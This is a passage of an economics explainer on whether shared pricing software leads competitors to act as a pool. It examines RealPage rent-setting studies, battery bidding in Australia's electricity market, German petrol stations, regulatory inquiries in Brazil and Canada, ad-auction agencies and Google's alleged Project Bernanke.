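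In 2009, buildings with the software charged about 4% less than buildings without it in the same metropolitan area and rent quartile. By 2015, they charged about 3% more and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Calder-Wang and Kim also report that buildings with the software had higher occupancy during the recession, but the evidence for that is weaker because their preferred estimate of the 2009 occupancy difference is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

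The rent cuts support RealPage's claim that its software lowers rents when demand drops. They are harder to reconcile with the Department of Justice's complaint, which quotes RealPage executives who wanted landlords to "avoid the race to the bottom in down markets". Both accounts could be true of different periods. RealPage introduced AIRM in 2020, after Calder-Wang and Kim's data end, so their results describe the older products, YieldStar and LRO, and cannot show how AIRM behaved in a downturn.

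More tenants were exposed to the rent increases than to the cuts. The software was used for about 10% of the homes in the data in 2009, when it lowered rents, and 33% in 2018, when users charged about 2% more than non-users. Faster price changes can make the market more efficient and still cost tenants money. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were about 29% below the most profitable level from 2016 to 2019, so a landlord who switched in those years to good software that optimized for that landlord alone would have raised rents without any pooling.

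### Rents rose with the number of users nearby

Comparing neighbourhoods gives a better indication of pooling. If the software only helps landlords keep up with the market, wider use in a neighbourhood should move its clients' rents and occupancy in the same direction. If it pools its clients, wider use should raise their rents and lower their occupancy, because a tenant who leaves one client is more likely to move to another.

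Calder-Wang and Kim find the second pattern. Within a metropolitan area, they follow census tracts (small statistical neighbourhoods) as the share of homes using each product changes. When YieldStar's share of a tract rises by ten percentage points, YieldStar buildings there charge about 0.4% more and their occupancy falls by 0.4 percentage points. For LRO the figures are 0.7% and 0.6 points. Growing demand should have raised occupancy along with rents, so it is unlikely to explain both changes.

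The other product's share made no measurable difference at this level. Across zip codes, which are larger, it had a statistically significant association with occupancy, but in opposite directions for the two products, which is difficult to interpret. Calder-Wang and Kim do not treat any of these comparisons as conclusive, because an unmeasured rise in landlords' costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy.

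### Inferring the objective from rents

They therefore run a conduct test. They first estimate how readily tenants move, using rents, occupancy and census data from ten cities between 2009 and 2019. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1%, they would together lose only 1.3% of their tenants, because many tenants who leave one building move to another.

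Rent is a cost plus a markup, but researchers see only the total. Once they know how tenants respond to rents, they can calculate the markup implied by each hypothesis about what rents are set to maximize. Subtracting that markup from the rent gives an implied cost, and the test compares how plausible the implied costs are.

Suppose two landlords have no costs and each fills 50 homes at a rent of 50, the rent that maximizes their combined profit. A researcher who assumes the software maximizes each landlord's profit separately would calculate a markup of 25 and conclude that each home costs the landlord 25. A researcher who assumes it maximizes their combined profit would calculate a markup of 50 and a cost of zero. The researchers couldn't tell from data on these two landlords alone which assumption is right.

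On a second street, tenants are half as likely to move next door, so that

q_i = 100 − 2p_i + 0.5p_j

The pooled rent is now 33.3, and each landlord again fills 50 homes. The implied cost of running an apartment is still zero if we assume pooled advice, but if we assume own-client advice it is 8.3, down from 25 on the first street. That cost shouldn't depend on how easily tenants could move next door. It would have to under the own-client hypothesis, so pooling fits the two streets better.

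Calder-Wang and Kim make the same comparison across thousands of buildings, measuring how closely each building's rivals match it in age, quality and number of bedrooms. They also allow costs to rise steeply as a building fills up. A test statistic above 1.96 supports joint profit maximization, and one below −1.96 supports separate maximization. For 2009 to 2017, they report 2.67 for LRO users and 2.93 for RealPage users in the text, but 2.21 and 2.82 in the table of results. All four figures support joint maximization among users of the same software. The statistic for fully joint maximization across the two groups is 0.46, so there is no significant evidence that they priced jointly with each other.

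The finding holds when Calder-Wang and Kim treat all buildings under one management company as a single firm, so common management doesn't explain it. But it depends on the assumption that the features used to measure rivalry are unrelated to unmeasured costs. If maintenance workers charged more in areas full of similar new buildings, for example, their wages could show up in the test as pooling.

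The test also does not measure the internalization weight λ. It favours λ = 1 over λ = 0, but it favours λ = 0.1 over λ = 0 at least as strongly. When Calder-Wang and Kim compare λ = 0.9 with λ = 1, the statistic is 0.8 for LRO users and 2.0 for RealPage users, so the test barely separates the two values even for RealPage. The evidence that landlords gave some weight to other users' profits when setting rents is therefore stronger than the evidence that they counted those profits in full.

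### What pooling cost tenants

The estimated cost to tenants is the markup at λ = 1 (full pooling) minus the markup at λ = 0. In the ten cities in 2019, it averaged $24.90 a month per home priced with the software, or 1.4% of the rent. The median was about $22, and the cost was at least $37 in a quarter of local markets. These figures would be too high if the true λ was below 1. They could also be too low, because they leave out any increases by landlords without the software, who face less competition when its users charge more.

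In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim give the cost as $53. The same calculations give $25 if YieldStar and LRO users are treated as two separate groups, and $53 if RealPage is assumed to have pooled all of them after buying LRO. The lower figure has better support. RealPage says that neither product had access to the other's database, and the test of full pooling across the merged company in 2018 and 2019 gives a statistic of 1.48, which is not significant. The $53 is best read as the possible cost of fully merging the two systems.

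The annual total appears to contain an arithmetic error. Calder-Wang and Kim multiply a monthly markup of $24.90 by 4.2 million homes to get about $105 million a month. Over twelve months that comes to $1.26 billion, but they report $1.5 billion and don't explain the difference. Reaching $1.5 billion would take a markup of about $30 or about 5 million homes. Even the corrected total is an extrapolation, because it applies a 2019 average from ten cities to the number of homes using the software nationwide in 2023.

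An earlier government estimate was higher. In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that coordinated pricing cost tenants in buildings with the software $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's research, so its figure is not independent evidence of pooling. A likely reason its estimate is so much higher than $25 is that it had data only for whole metropolitan areas and had to approximate how tenants would respond to rents. The merger cannot explain the difference, because the council treated YieldStar and LRO users as separate groups.

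### Pooled rents without pooled data

The results for LRO complicate the case against RealPage, which centres on confidential data. According to the Department of Justice, LRO users mostly typed in information about competitors themselves, some of it from public websites. LRO's main developer told ProPublica that he had relied on public data to avoid concerns about collusion. Yet the conduct test favours joint profit maximization among LRO users too, and LRO rents rose more than YieldStar rents as each product's local share grew. If the test is right, landlords can charge rents that maximize their joint profit without sharing their private records.

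Calder-Wang and Kim describe several ways this could happen, some of them unintentional. A programmer could have written the software to maximize joint profit, or the software could have underestimated how many tenants a rent increase drives away. For example, if the two landlords on the street had always raised their rents together, past data would show only the loss of tenants after a joint increase, which is smaller than the loss when one landlord raises rent alone. Software that learned from those data would recommend the pooled rent of 50 without anyone having intended it.

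Direct contact between landlords is another possible explanation for joint pricing. The Department of Justice alleges that in September 2020 a director at Camden, a large landlord, asked counterparts at two competitors, Greystar and LivCor, about their rent increases for renewing tenants. Camden then allegedly raised its own limit on such increases to match LivCor's gains. LRO's user-group meetings were separate from those for YieldStar and AIRM, so personal contacts might also produce joint pricing within each group but not between them. The alleged 2020 exchanges came after the period that Calder-Wang and Kim study.

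RealPage's purchase of LRO might have helped distinguish between these explanations. If the company had begun to set rents for all its clients together, rents should have risen most where the two products had split the market evenly. Calder-Wang and Kim find no significant change. They think the two systems probably remained separate, but acknowledge that the result would also fit a market with no coordination.

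The researchers never saw the algorithms, so they cannot determine which explanation is right. Their slides describe the results as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

### Better information or collusion

The conduct test also makes the standard assumption that landlords know the demand they face, so it does not allow for rents that changed because the software gave landlords better information. Calder-Wang and colleagues address this problem in a preliminary draft from January 2026 by calculating which costs could justify the observed rents if each landlord acted alone, whatever information the landlords had about the market that year.

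On the two-landlord street with known demand, a rent of 50 makes sense for landlords acting alone only if each home costs them 25. Allowing for different information widens the range of costs that could explain a given rent. If every cost in that range were implausible, better information could not explain the rent, and the landlords would need another reason not to undercut each other, such as fear of retaliation. Rents that plausible costs can explain are in what Calder-Wang and colleagues call a "gray zone".

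This is a stricter standard for finding collusion, because it gives landlords the benefit of the doubt about what they knew. The draft's abstract does not report how much of the rent increase counts as collusion under this standard. The method also relies on Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier estimates of tenant demand, so errors in them would affect both studies.

### Do full buildings leave anything to gain?

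In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* (2026), Doane, Froeb and colleagues accept that common use of RealPage may have raised rents by about 1.5%, which is how they read an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. They argue that the nature of apartment markets explains why this is below the double-digit overcharges usually associated with cartels. American apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026, so in their view landlords have little room to take one another's tenants, and pooling therefore can't raise rents much.

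The argument builds on the model in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, by three of the same economists. Two of the three, Luke Froeb and Steven Tschantz, disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. A fair objection to the $25 estimate follows from the model. Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model keeps full buildings among tenants' choices, so it may overstate how easily tenants can move between buildings and, as a result, the gain from pooling.

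However, landlords partly choose how full their buildings are. Pooled rents leave more homes empty, so high occupancy is not a fixed limit on the effect of pooling. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, buildings with the software were 91.6% full, compared with 93.6% for the rest. At that rate, an average-sized building with the software, which has 265 homes, would have about 22 vacant.

Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts should lower rents. A landlord who is unsure about future demand may leave an apartment empty, hoping someone will soon pay more for it, and good forecasts reduce the value of waiting. But during the recovery, buildings with the software charged more than comparable buildings and had more vacancies. The theory could still be right if other effects of the software outweighed the benefit of better forecasts, but this evidence gives tenants little reason to expect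 the software to lower rents overall.

Another, simpler explanation for the small markup is that few tenants who leave a building over its rent move to one that uses the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79% of these tenants move to housing outside their data, such as single-family homes and small buildings. At most 21% move to another building in the data, and only some of those buildings use the same software. This limits what a provider could gain for its clients by raising rents, even if it counted every client's profit in full. By this reasoning, the harm should be greatest where a single provider serves most of the alternatives. In Irvine, California, 92% of the apartment buildings in the data used pricing software by 2019.

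## What do electricity and petrol markets show?

In Australia's wholesale electricity market, the bids, the prices and the rules that turn bids into prices are all public. Researchers can therefore calculate what a bidder would have earned with a different bid, whereas those who study rents have to estimate what a landlord would have earned at a different rent. Eschenbaum used this to measure λ, the weight that software bidding for one client gives to the profits of its other clients. This is probably the most direct estimate of λ so far.

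### How a battery sells power

A grid battery earns money by charging when power is cheap, usually around midday when solar panels produce the most, and selling in the evening when power is expensive. Its main cost is the missed chance to sell the same energy later, since energy it sells at six o'clock is no longer available at seven.

Each region holds an auction every five minutes. A battery's offer, called a bid stack, lists up to ten prices and the amount of power offered at each. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and every successful seller receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Power offered above that price stays in the battery. Owners must fix their prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but they can move power from one price to another until the auction.

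With 288 auctions a day, owners leave the bidding to software. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, the two largest commercial products, forecast prices from market data and the battery's condition, then calculate and submit the bids. Owners set limits, such as how much risk to take, and can override a bid, though Eschenbaum thinks few do. The study matched 42 batteries to their software using company filings and public statements. Tesla's and Fluence's software ran about two thirds of those batteries' combined capacity.

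Batteries that run on the same software tend to change their bids at similar times. In July 2025 the market operator began to publish how full each region's batteries were. After that, the correlation in the timing of bid changes between two batteries in the same region rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for pairs that shared a software provider and stayed below 0.05 for other pairs. Software that optimizes for each client separately would also produce this pattern if it used the same forecast for all of them, so Eschenbaum needed a test of whose profits the bids served.

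### Re-running the auction

The test looks for power that a battery could have sold at a profit but held back. Eschenbaum takes the bid stack that a battery actually submitted and moves some of the power priced just above the market price down to it. The other bids stay as they were, and an open-source copy of the operator's program runs the auction again. Given the original bids, this copy comes within 5 cents per megawatt-hour of the official price in the median case and within $20 in 97% of cases. (Amounts for this market are in Australian dollars.)

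Suppose a battery is selling 40 megawatts at $120 per megawatt-hour and holding back another 10. The stored energy would be worth $110 per megawatt-hour later in the evening. If the battery sold the extra 10 megawatts now, the price would fall to $119. The owner would make $9 on each extra megawatt-hour and lose $1 on each of the 40 it was already selling, for a net gain of $50 an hour, so software that optimizes for this owner alone would sell the extra power.

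Now suppose other firms' batteries on the same software are selling 100 megawatts. They would lose $100 an hour from the lower price. Software that holds the power back gives up $50 for one client to save the others $100, so it behaves as if λ were at least 0.5.

Eschenbaum made 49,481 such changes to the bids of 19 batteries in evening auctions between April 2025 and February 2026, using a model of each battery to estimate the value of keeping energy for later. The owner's gain also included the effect on any other batteries it owned in the region. Eschenbaum then chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that gave the smallest sum of squared unexplained gains.

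### A threshold at 30%

The results depend on the provider's share of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. For shares between about 30% and 70%, the estimate of λ was 1 for Tesla. For Fluence, it was 0.74 at the lower end of that range and 1 above 40%. Below 30%, counting other clients' profits improved the fit by 1% at most. Above 70%, there were too few auctions with more than one owner to estimate λ.

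The share excludes gas and hydroelectric plants, so a provider can pass 30% without dominating the whole electricity market. Tesla's share in Queensland was between 30% and 70% in 98% of evening auctions, and Fluence's share in Victoria was in that range in 80%.

The software may have the same objective below 30% as above it. In the earlier example, even fully pooled software would sell the extra 10 megawatts if the other clients were selling less than 50 megawatts between them, because they would lose less than the owner gained. Eschenbaum argues that the threshold is genuine because the sample below 30% is large enough to reveal an effect as big as the one above it. But a pooled objective would have a smaller effect at low shares, so the threshold may just be where the effect of pooling becomes noticeable. This means 30% is not a safe limit to apply to other markets.

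The evidence that λ is above zero is also stronger than the evidence that it is close to 1. Selling more power nearly always lowers the price and costs the other clients money. Giving those losses more weight therefore nearly always accounts for more of the forgone profit, which pushes the estimate towards 1. When Eschenbaum randomly reassigned the other clients' losses among Tesla's auctions, the estimate was still 1 in most trials. For Fluence, it rarely rose above 0.5.

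The fit is more informative. In the 30–70% range, the other clients' actual losses accounted for 14–28% of Tesla's unexplained total, while the reassigned losses seldom accounted for more than 5%. Even full pooling leaves more than 70% unexplained, so the batteries must also have held back power for reasons the model doesn't capture.

### Other explanations for the restraint

A lower price reduces the profit of every battery that is selling, whatever software it uses, so the test might seem to find concern for the profits of any group of batteries. To check this, Eschenbaum assembled 500 placebo groups for each provider from batteries with other owners and other software, matched to the real group in number and capacity. None explained the forgone profit as well as the real group did. For Fluence, the real group improved the fit by 9.7%, compared with an average of 2.1% for the placebo groups.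 For Tesla, the figures were 19.6% and 13.2%, so about two thirds of the apparent effect would appear for almost any similar group of batteries.

The test also relies on hindsight, because it judges each bid by a price that nobody knew when the software submitted it. If hindsight explained the result, the effect should be strongest for bids submitted long before the auction. Instead, it was strongest for bids the software changed in the last 15 minutes, and it disappeared for bids more than an hour old.

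Eschenbaum also estimated the weight that a battery's bids give to other batteries with the same owner, which should be 1. The estimate was 1 for Tesla's clients, and using that weight improved the fit by 12%. Fluence's clients rarely own two batteries in one region, so this check provides almost no evidence about Fluence.

Owners may have costs that the model misses, such as extra wear or warranty terms. To explain the Fluence results without pooling, these costs would have to be between $8 and $28 per megawatt-hour, depending on the provider's share. For Tesla, they would have to be $16 in one range of share and $59 in another, and in the other two ranges no such cost would be enough. Eschenbaum regards anything above $11 as implausible, but that figure is the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy when Eschenbaum varied the model's numerical settings. It does not measure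 owners' costs, so costs missing from the model could still explain part of the Fluence result.

Eschenbaum never saw the code, and the study does not show that anyone at Tesla or Fluence intended to pool clients. The checks also don't rule out an unintended error like the one that could affect rent software. If a provider's batteries tend to sell more at the same time, software that learned from those episodes would overestimate how much one battery's sales lower the price. Even if it counted only the owner's profit, it would then sell less from each battery, and electricity users would still pay a higher price.

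This is one author's study of one market over eleven months. It supports the rent conduct test with a different method and better data, but other researchers would need to reproduce the result before anyone could treat a λ near 1 as typical of shared software.

### Who gave up money and who received it

When the software holds back power that a client could have sold at a profit, that client loses too. Eschenbaum isolates the cases in which selling more would have earned a battery's owner a profit but cost other firms with batteries on the same software even more. In the sampled auctions, the owners gave up $28,600, which let those other firms keep $54,200. Owners of batteries on a different provider's software kept a further $27,300, so they benefited from the restraint just as a landlord who stays out of a pool does.

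A client who loses in one auction may gain in the next, when another client's battery is held back. But a client whose battery is often the one held back could lose overall, and Eschenbaum does not report totals for each owner. Of the profit that holding back a battery protected at other batteries on the same software, 83% went to batteries owned by other firms. A regulator who measured concentration by ownership would count those firms as independent competitors.

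Electricity users lost far more than any client. In the relevant auctions, the extra sale that was best for the owner would have lowered the price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour in the median case and $2.70 on average, or about 2% of the average price in the auctions studied. Because every megawatt-hour in the region sells at the auction price, Eschenbaum estimates that consumers lose about $5.5 million a year. Most of that money goes to power stations and other sellers that don't use the software.

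Eschenbaum considers $5.5 million conservative, because the calculation changes one battery's bid at a time and holds the others fixed. The figure could also be too high, because it includes auctions in which selling more would have been profitable even after subtracting the other clients' losses. Pooling cannot explain why a battery held back in those auctions. The cost could grow as owners build more batteries. The batteries in the study whose provider was known had 6.6 gigawatts of capacity. At the end of 2025, batteries made up about 29 of the 64 gigawatts of projects seeking a grid connection, or 46%.

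### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied whether pricing software of any kind weakens competition between petrol stations. They used the pump prices that German stations must disclose. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) identifies likely adopters by abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if it changed in at least two of these ways within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

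Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station that expects business to improve may be more willing to pay for it. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would, reasoning that headquarters might help pay for it. This works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin through the station's adoption and in no other way. A brand that changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software would distort the result.

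Assad and colleagues estimate with this method that adoption raised a station's margin, the price minus costs, by about 15%. They find an increase only at stations with a competitor in their local market. This is evidence against the idea that the software merely gauged demand better, since that should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

The comparison among small markets is more revealing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (An earlier draft by Assad and co-authors gave smaller figures: 9% for adoption in general, and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted.)

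A provider that maximized its clients' combined profit would produce this pattern. If only one of two competing stations subscribes, that station gets the same advice it would get from a provider that considered each client separately, because there is no other client's profit to count. But Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems, but that doesn't establish whether two competing stations both had it.

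Separate algorithms could reach the same margins by learning that price cuts don't pay. In markets where every station adopted an algorithm, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. On the two-landlord street, a landlord gains by cutting the rent from 50 to 37.5 only if the neighbour stays at 50. If the neighbour matches the cut at once, each landlord earns 2,344 instead of 2,500. Own-client software that takes the neighbour's response into account would therefore leave the rent at 50, even though λ is zero.

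The German data therefore cannot distinguish a common provider's design from algorithms that learned to avoid price cuts. Harrington's test for an agreement, which is whether average prices rise as more firms subscribe, works only if the firms share a provider. A rule against counting other clients' profits would have no effect if separate programs had learned not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software that stations use, which would help to show which explanation is right.

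### Inquiries in Brazil and Canada

Competition authorities in Brazil and Canada have investigated companies that advise petrol stations on prices. Brazil has settled with one company, but neither country has ruled that the companies' software broke the law.

In the Brazilian case, Intelprice's Aprix software combined each client's costs and sales with competitors' public pump prices to recommend a daily price, which the station's manager had to approve, according to *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026). A brochure warned that price wars leave every station worse off, and a webinar told clients, "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!" This advice would be equally natural from a provider with a pooled objective and from one that served each client separately and expected competitors to retaliate.

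Economists at CADE, the Brazilian competition authority, compared Aprix clients with other stations in the same municipalities between 2015 and 2022. They associated the software with petrol prices 0.5–0.8% higher and ethanol prices 0.7–1.1% higher. They called these effects low and warned that other factors could explain them. The true effect could also be larger. The economists didn't know when each station adopted the software, so they used early 2020 for all of them, which would make any change look smaller. The comparison stations also compete with Aprix's clients and may have raised their prices in response.

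CADE approved the settlement in April 2026. Intelprice agreed to keep competing clients' prices and strategies separate, give CADE access to the software, and sign no new contracts until these measures were in place. It also agreed to pay 70,803 reais, or about US$13,600. According to Oliveira Neto, Intelprice must notify CADE when a group of clients reaches 20% of a municipal market, though CADE's announcement refers to the company's market share. The settlement did not require Intelprice to redesign the algorithm.

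CADE says the company acknowledged its involvement in the conduct, but CADE's tribunal has not decided whether that conduct was illegal. The wider investigation was still open when CADE announced the settlement. *Aprix's pricing software under scrutiny by Brazil CADE* (Baumert, 2024) names one other target, Minaspetro, an association of fuel retailers in the state of Minas Gerais.

In July 2024, Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order requiring Kalibrate, which advises petrol stations on prices, to hand over records. The Bureau is examining this advice and what Kalibrate's products let stations see about their competitors. In November 2025, it closed a separate investigation of rent-setting software after finding that too few Canadian landlords used such software for it to harm competition substantially. The Bureau's public case list, which includes that decision, still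 describes the Kalibrate investigation as ongoing, with no conclusion of wrongdoing.

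## What happens when the clients are buyers, as in ad auctions?

When the clients are buyers, a provider that optimizes for them together lowers the prices they pay, at the sellers' expense. With landlords and battery owners, who are sellers, it raises prices at their customers' expense. Online advertising is the clearest case of clients as buyers. Websites and search engines auction advertising space each time someone opens a page or types a search, and one agency or software company often bids for several advertisers who want the same space.

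### One slot and three bidders

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three advertisers value a slot on a news site at 10, 8 and 5. Each does best to bid its true value, whatever the others bid, as *A Price-Per-Attention Auction Scheme Using Mouse Cursor Information* (2020) explains in a review of ad auctions. Bidding less would not lower the price, which another advertiser's bid sets, and it might lose the slot when the price is below its value. The advertiser that values the slot at 10 therefore wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

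If one agent bids for the first two advertisers, it can withhold the second bid. The winner then pays the next-highest bid, 5 instead of 8, and the news site loses 3. The same advertiser still gets the slot, so the 3 is purely a transfer from the news site to the winner. On the two-landlord street, pooling also left homes empty. In the ad auction, any such waste would come later, if publishers who earn less from advertising produce less for their readers.

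The second advertiser loses nothing by not bidding, since the first would have outbid it anyway. Any internalization weight λ above zero therefore makes the agent withhold its bid, and the price falls by 3 whether λ is 0.01 or 1. A test like Eschenbaum's would not detect this, because it checks whether one client gave up profit to help another.

A pooled service is also easier to sell here than in the rental market, where a landlord who stays out of a pool still benefits from the neighbours' higher rents. If the first advertiser stayed out of this auction's pool and bid alone, the agent would have no reason to withhold its other client's bid of 8, and the first advertiser would pay 8. Joining the pool saves it 3, so an agent on a fixed fee could charge for pooling.

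The publisher's loss grows faster than the agent's market share, because withholding bids only helps when the agent represents both of the top two bidders. Suppose each of the three advertisers has a 30% chance of using one agency and a 30% chance of using another, and each agency submits only its highest client's bid. The publisher then loses 0.8 on average. If the agencies merge, so that each advertiser has a 60% chance of using the combined agency, the average loss rises to 2.2, more than a quarter of the original price. (This includes the chance that the agency represents all three advertisers, in which case the winner pays nothing.)

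Publishers can protect themselves with a minimum price. If the minimum is 7, withholding the second bid saves the winner only 1. But publishers don't know in advance what a slot is worth to advertisers, and a minimum of 7 leaves the slot empty whenever no advertiser values it at 7 or more.

### Search pages with several slots

A search engine sells several slots on a page, and the higher ones attract more clicks. In a generalized second-price auction, each winner pays the next bid down for every click. If there are two slots, an agent for the first two advertisers would lower the second bid from 8 to just above the third bid of 5. It would not withhold the second bid entirely, because that client can still win the lower slot. The second client keeps its slot at the same price, while the first pays just over 5 a click instead of 8.

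The main alternative to the generalized second-price auction is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each winner for what its presence costs the other bidders. With a single slot, both formats reduce to the second-price auction. In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (2020), Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta compare the two formats when an agency's clients bid against independent advertisers. They find that the generalized second-price auction raises less revenue and is worse at giving slots to the advertisers who value them most.

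### What agency mergers cost the search engine

Companies that bid against each other for a search term may also be business partners. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) gives the example of Hilton and Expedia, which both sell rooms in Hilton's New York hotels and both advertise on searches such as "hotel New York". Expedia takes a commission on each Hilton room it sells, and Hilton may even subsidize Expedia's advertising, although this raises the price of Hilton's own ads. An agency that bid for both could save them money at the search engine's expense.

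Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From mad men to maths men*, used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to measure the effect of such overlaps. They used a machine-learning algorithm to sort keywords into thematic groups, treated each group as a separate market, and measured how far bidding in each market had become concentrated in a few intermediaries.

Simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets could mislead, because advertisers may choose their agencies partly according to how expensive their keywords are. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used changes in concentration that came from mergers and acquisitions among the agencies. The price of one group of keywords is unlikely to motivate a merger between agencies with clients in many industries. The average rise in concentration from these deals reduced the platform's revenue by about 11%.

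The estimate is good evidence that concentration among bidding agents costs the seller money, but it does not separate the effect of a pooled objective from other effects of concentration. As Decarolis and Rovigatti point out, intermediaries also automate bids and combine clients' data. A larger agency might learn from one client's results that certain keywords attract few buyers and bid less on them for everyone, so each client would pay less even at λ = 0. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, an earlier version of the study found that costs fell when the merging agencies represented competing bidders. That finding fits weaker rivalry more closely than improved data, though one client's data are also most useful to another that wants the same keywords.

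Researchers on automated bidding have also studied coordination as a service to advertisers. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) studies how agencies can coordinate bids to improve their clients' results. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2025) studies the same problem for bidders that aim to maximize advertising value rather than profit. Many advertisers instruct their software to do this, usually with a budget or a required return.

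That instruction changes who loses. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of 80 and slots cost 8 each, so it buys 10. If its software holds back a competing client's bids and the price falls to 5, the advertiser buys 16. Publishers still receive 80 from this advertiser but supply six more slots. They lose whatever other advertisers would have paid for those six, and a study that measured only each advertiser's spending would miss that loss.

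### When the seller also runs the bidding software

The 11% estimate leaves out the search engine's response. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, some platforms were considering offering algorithmic bidding tools directly to advertisers, who could then bypass intermediaries. Decarolis warned that this "could be quite dangerous", because platforms could use it to keep their monopoly power and profits.

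Unlike an agency, a platform that sells the slots gains from higher prices. Suppose it keeps 20% of the price in the three-bidder auction. It earns 1.60 when the winner pays 8 but only 1 when the winner pays 5, so it gains nothing by withholding the second bid. If it bids for both of the top two advertisers, it could raise the second bid to just below 10 and charge the winner almost the full value of the slot. An intermediary that controls both bids can set the price anywhere from 5 to 10, so the effect on the publisher depends on whom the intermediary serves.

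### Google's Project Bernanke

Google is on both sides of many auctions for ad space on other companies' websites. Advertisers bid through its buying tool, Google Ads, and publishers sell through its exchange, AdX. A group of US states led by Texas alleges in a lawsuit that Google used this position in a secret program called Project Bernanke. When the two highest bids both came through Google Ads, Google allegedly dropped the second-highest, charged the winner as if it were still there, and paid the publisher based on the third-highest.

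The Australian trade publication Mi3 reproduces the states' example in *Three ways 17 US states say Google fleeced billions advertisers and publishers*. Ford wins an auction to show one advertisement on a newspaper's site and pays $18. Google prices the slot at $9, takes a 20% fee and passes the remaining $7.20 to the newspaper. The other $9 goes into a pool that Google controls. If Google had priced the slot at $18, the newspaper would have received $14.40. The states say Google's own analysis found that the program cut publishers' revenue by more than 40%.

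The same conduct in the three-bidder auction shows how this differs from an agency that serves its clients. The table leaves out ordinary fees.

| What the intermediary does | Winner pays | Publisher receives | Intermediary holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits both clients' bids | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Withholds the second bid and passes on the saving | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Withholds the second bid and keeps the saving | 8 | 5 | 3 |

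The publisher loses the same amount in the second and third rows, but an advertiser gains only in the second. Neither side could easily tell which had happened. In the third row, the winner pays 8, as it would in an honest second-price auction, and the publisher receives 5, as it would if the second advertiser had not taken part.

Google allegedly used the pool to raise other bids from Google Ads customers, so that those customers won auctions they would otherwise have lost. The US Justice Department's separate complaint, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Google Manipulates Its Fees to Keep More High Value Impressions*, gives an example in which the two highest bidders in Google Ads' internal auction offer $1.00 and $0.96 per thousand views. After a 14% fee, Google would submit bids of $0.86 and $0.83. Under Bernanke, it instead submitted a first bid of $1.20, more than the advertiser had offered.

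Suppose the pool holds the 3 from the first auction. In a second auction, a Google Ads customer values a slot at 6 and an advertiser using another buying tool bids 7. Without Bernanke, the other advertiser wins and pays 6. If Google raises its customer's bid above 7, the customer wins at a price of 7. The customer pays 6 and the pool pays the remaining 1. The second publisher gains 1, but the advertiser who valued the slot more loses it. The Google Ads customer gains nothing, because it pays what the slot is worth to it. Google uses money from the first auction to take a sale from a competing buying tool.

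If Google spent the whole pool this way, publishers as a group would get much of the money back, but it would go to different publishers. Some would gain by selling slots that nobody else wanted. Search Engine Land's *Marketers not surprised by Google's Project Bernanke, Jedi Blue* quotes a report that the program used data on past bids to win auctions that other tools would have won or that would "go unfilled". The states say that in the later version, Global Bernanke, Google acted only on AdX, where it could see every bid. They allege that this lowered auctions' closing prices, according to AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue*.

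According to the states, Google used its customers' bids in this program to increase its own share of the market. Neither λ = 0 nor λ = 1 describes the program, because an own-client service would have submitted the second bid and a pooled service would have let the winner pay less.

In court filings quoted in ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*, Google acknowledged that it did not tell publishers the details of Bernanke. It denied that the program gave it an unfair advantage and said the program used data comparable to what other buying tools keep. This response addresses the complaint about data better than the one about the missing bid. An independent buying tool could also withhold a client's bid, but it would need to explain to the winning client why it charged $18 for a slot that cost $9.

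In April 2025, in the Justice Department's case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the worldwide markets for ad exchanges and for ad servers, the software publishers use to manage their advertising space. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied the two products. These findings help publishers, but they do not settle whether Bernanke was illegal. Castel (2025) notes in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* that Brinkema held the plaintiffs had not proved a separate market for advertiser networks, the part of the business that includes Google Ads.

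Castel, the federal judge in New York who oversees the private suits, ruled in October 2025 that publishers and advertisers could rely on some of Brinkema's findings without proving them again. Brinkema later refused to make Google sell AdX. She ordered most of the conduct changes the parties had proposed, according to AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*.

### MultiPlan and payments to doctors

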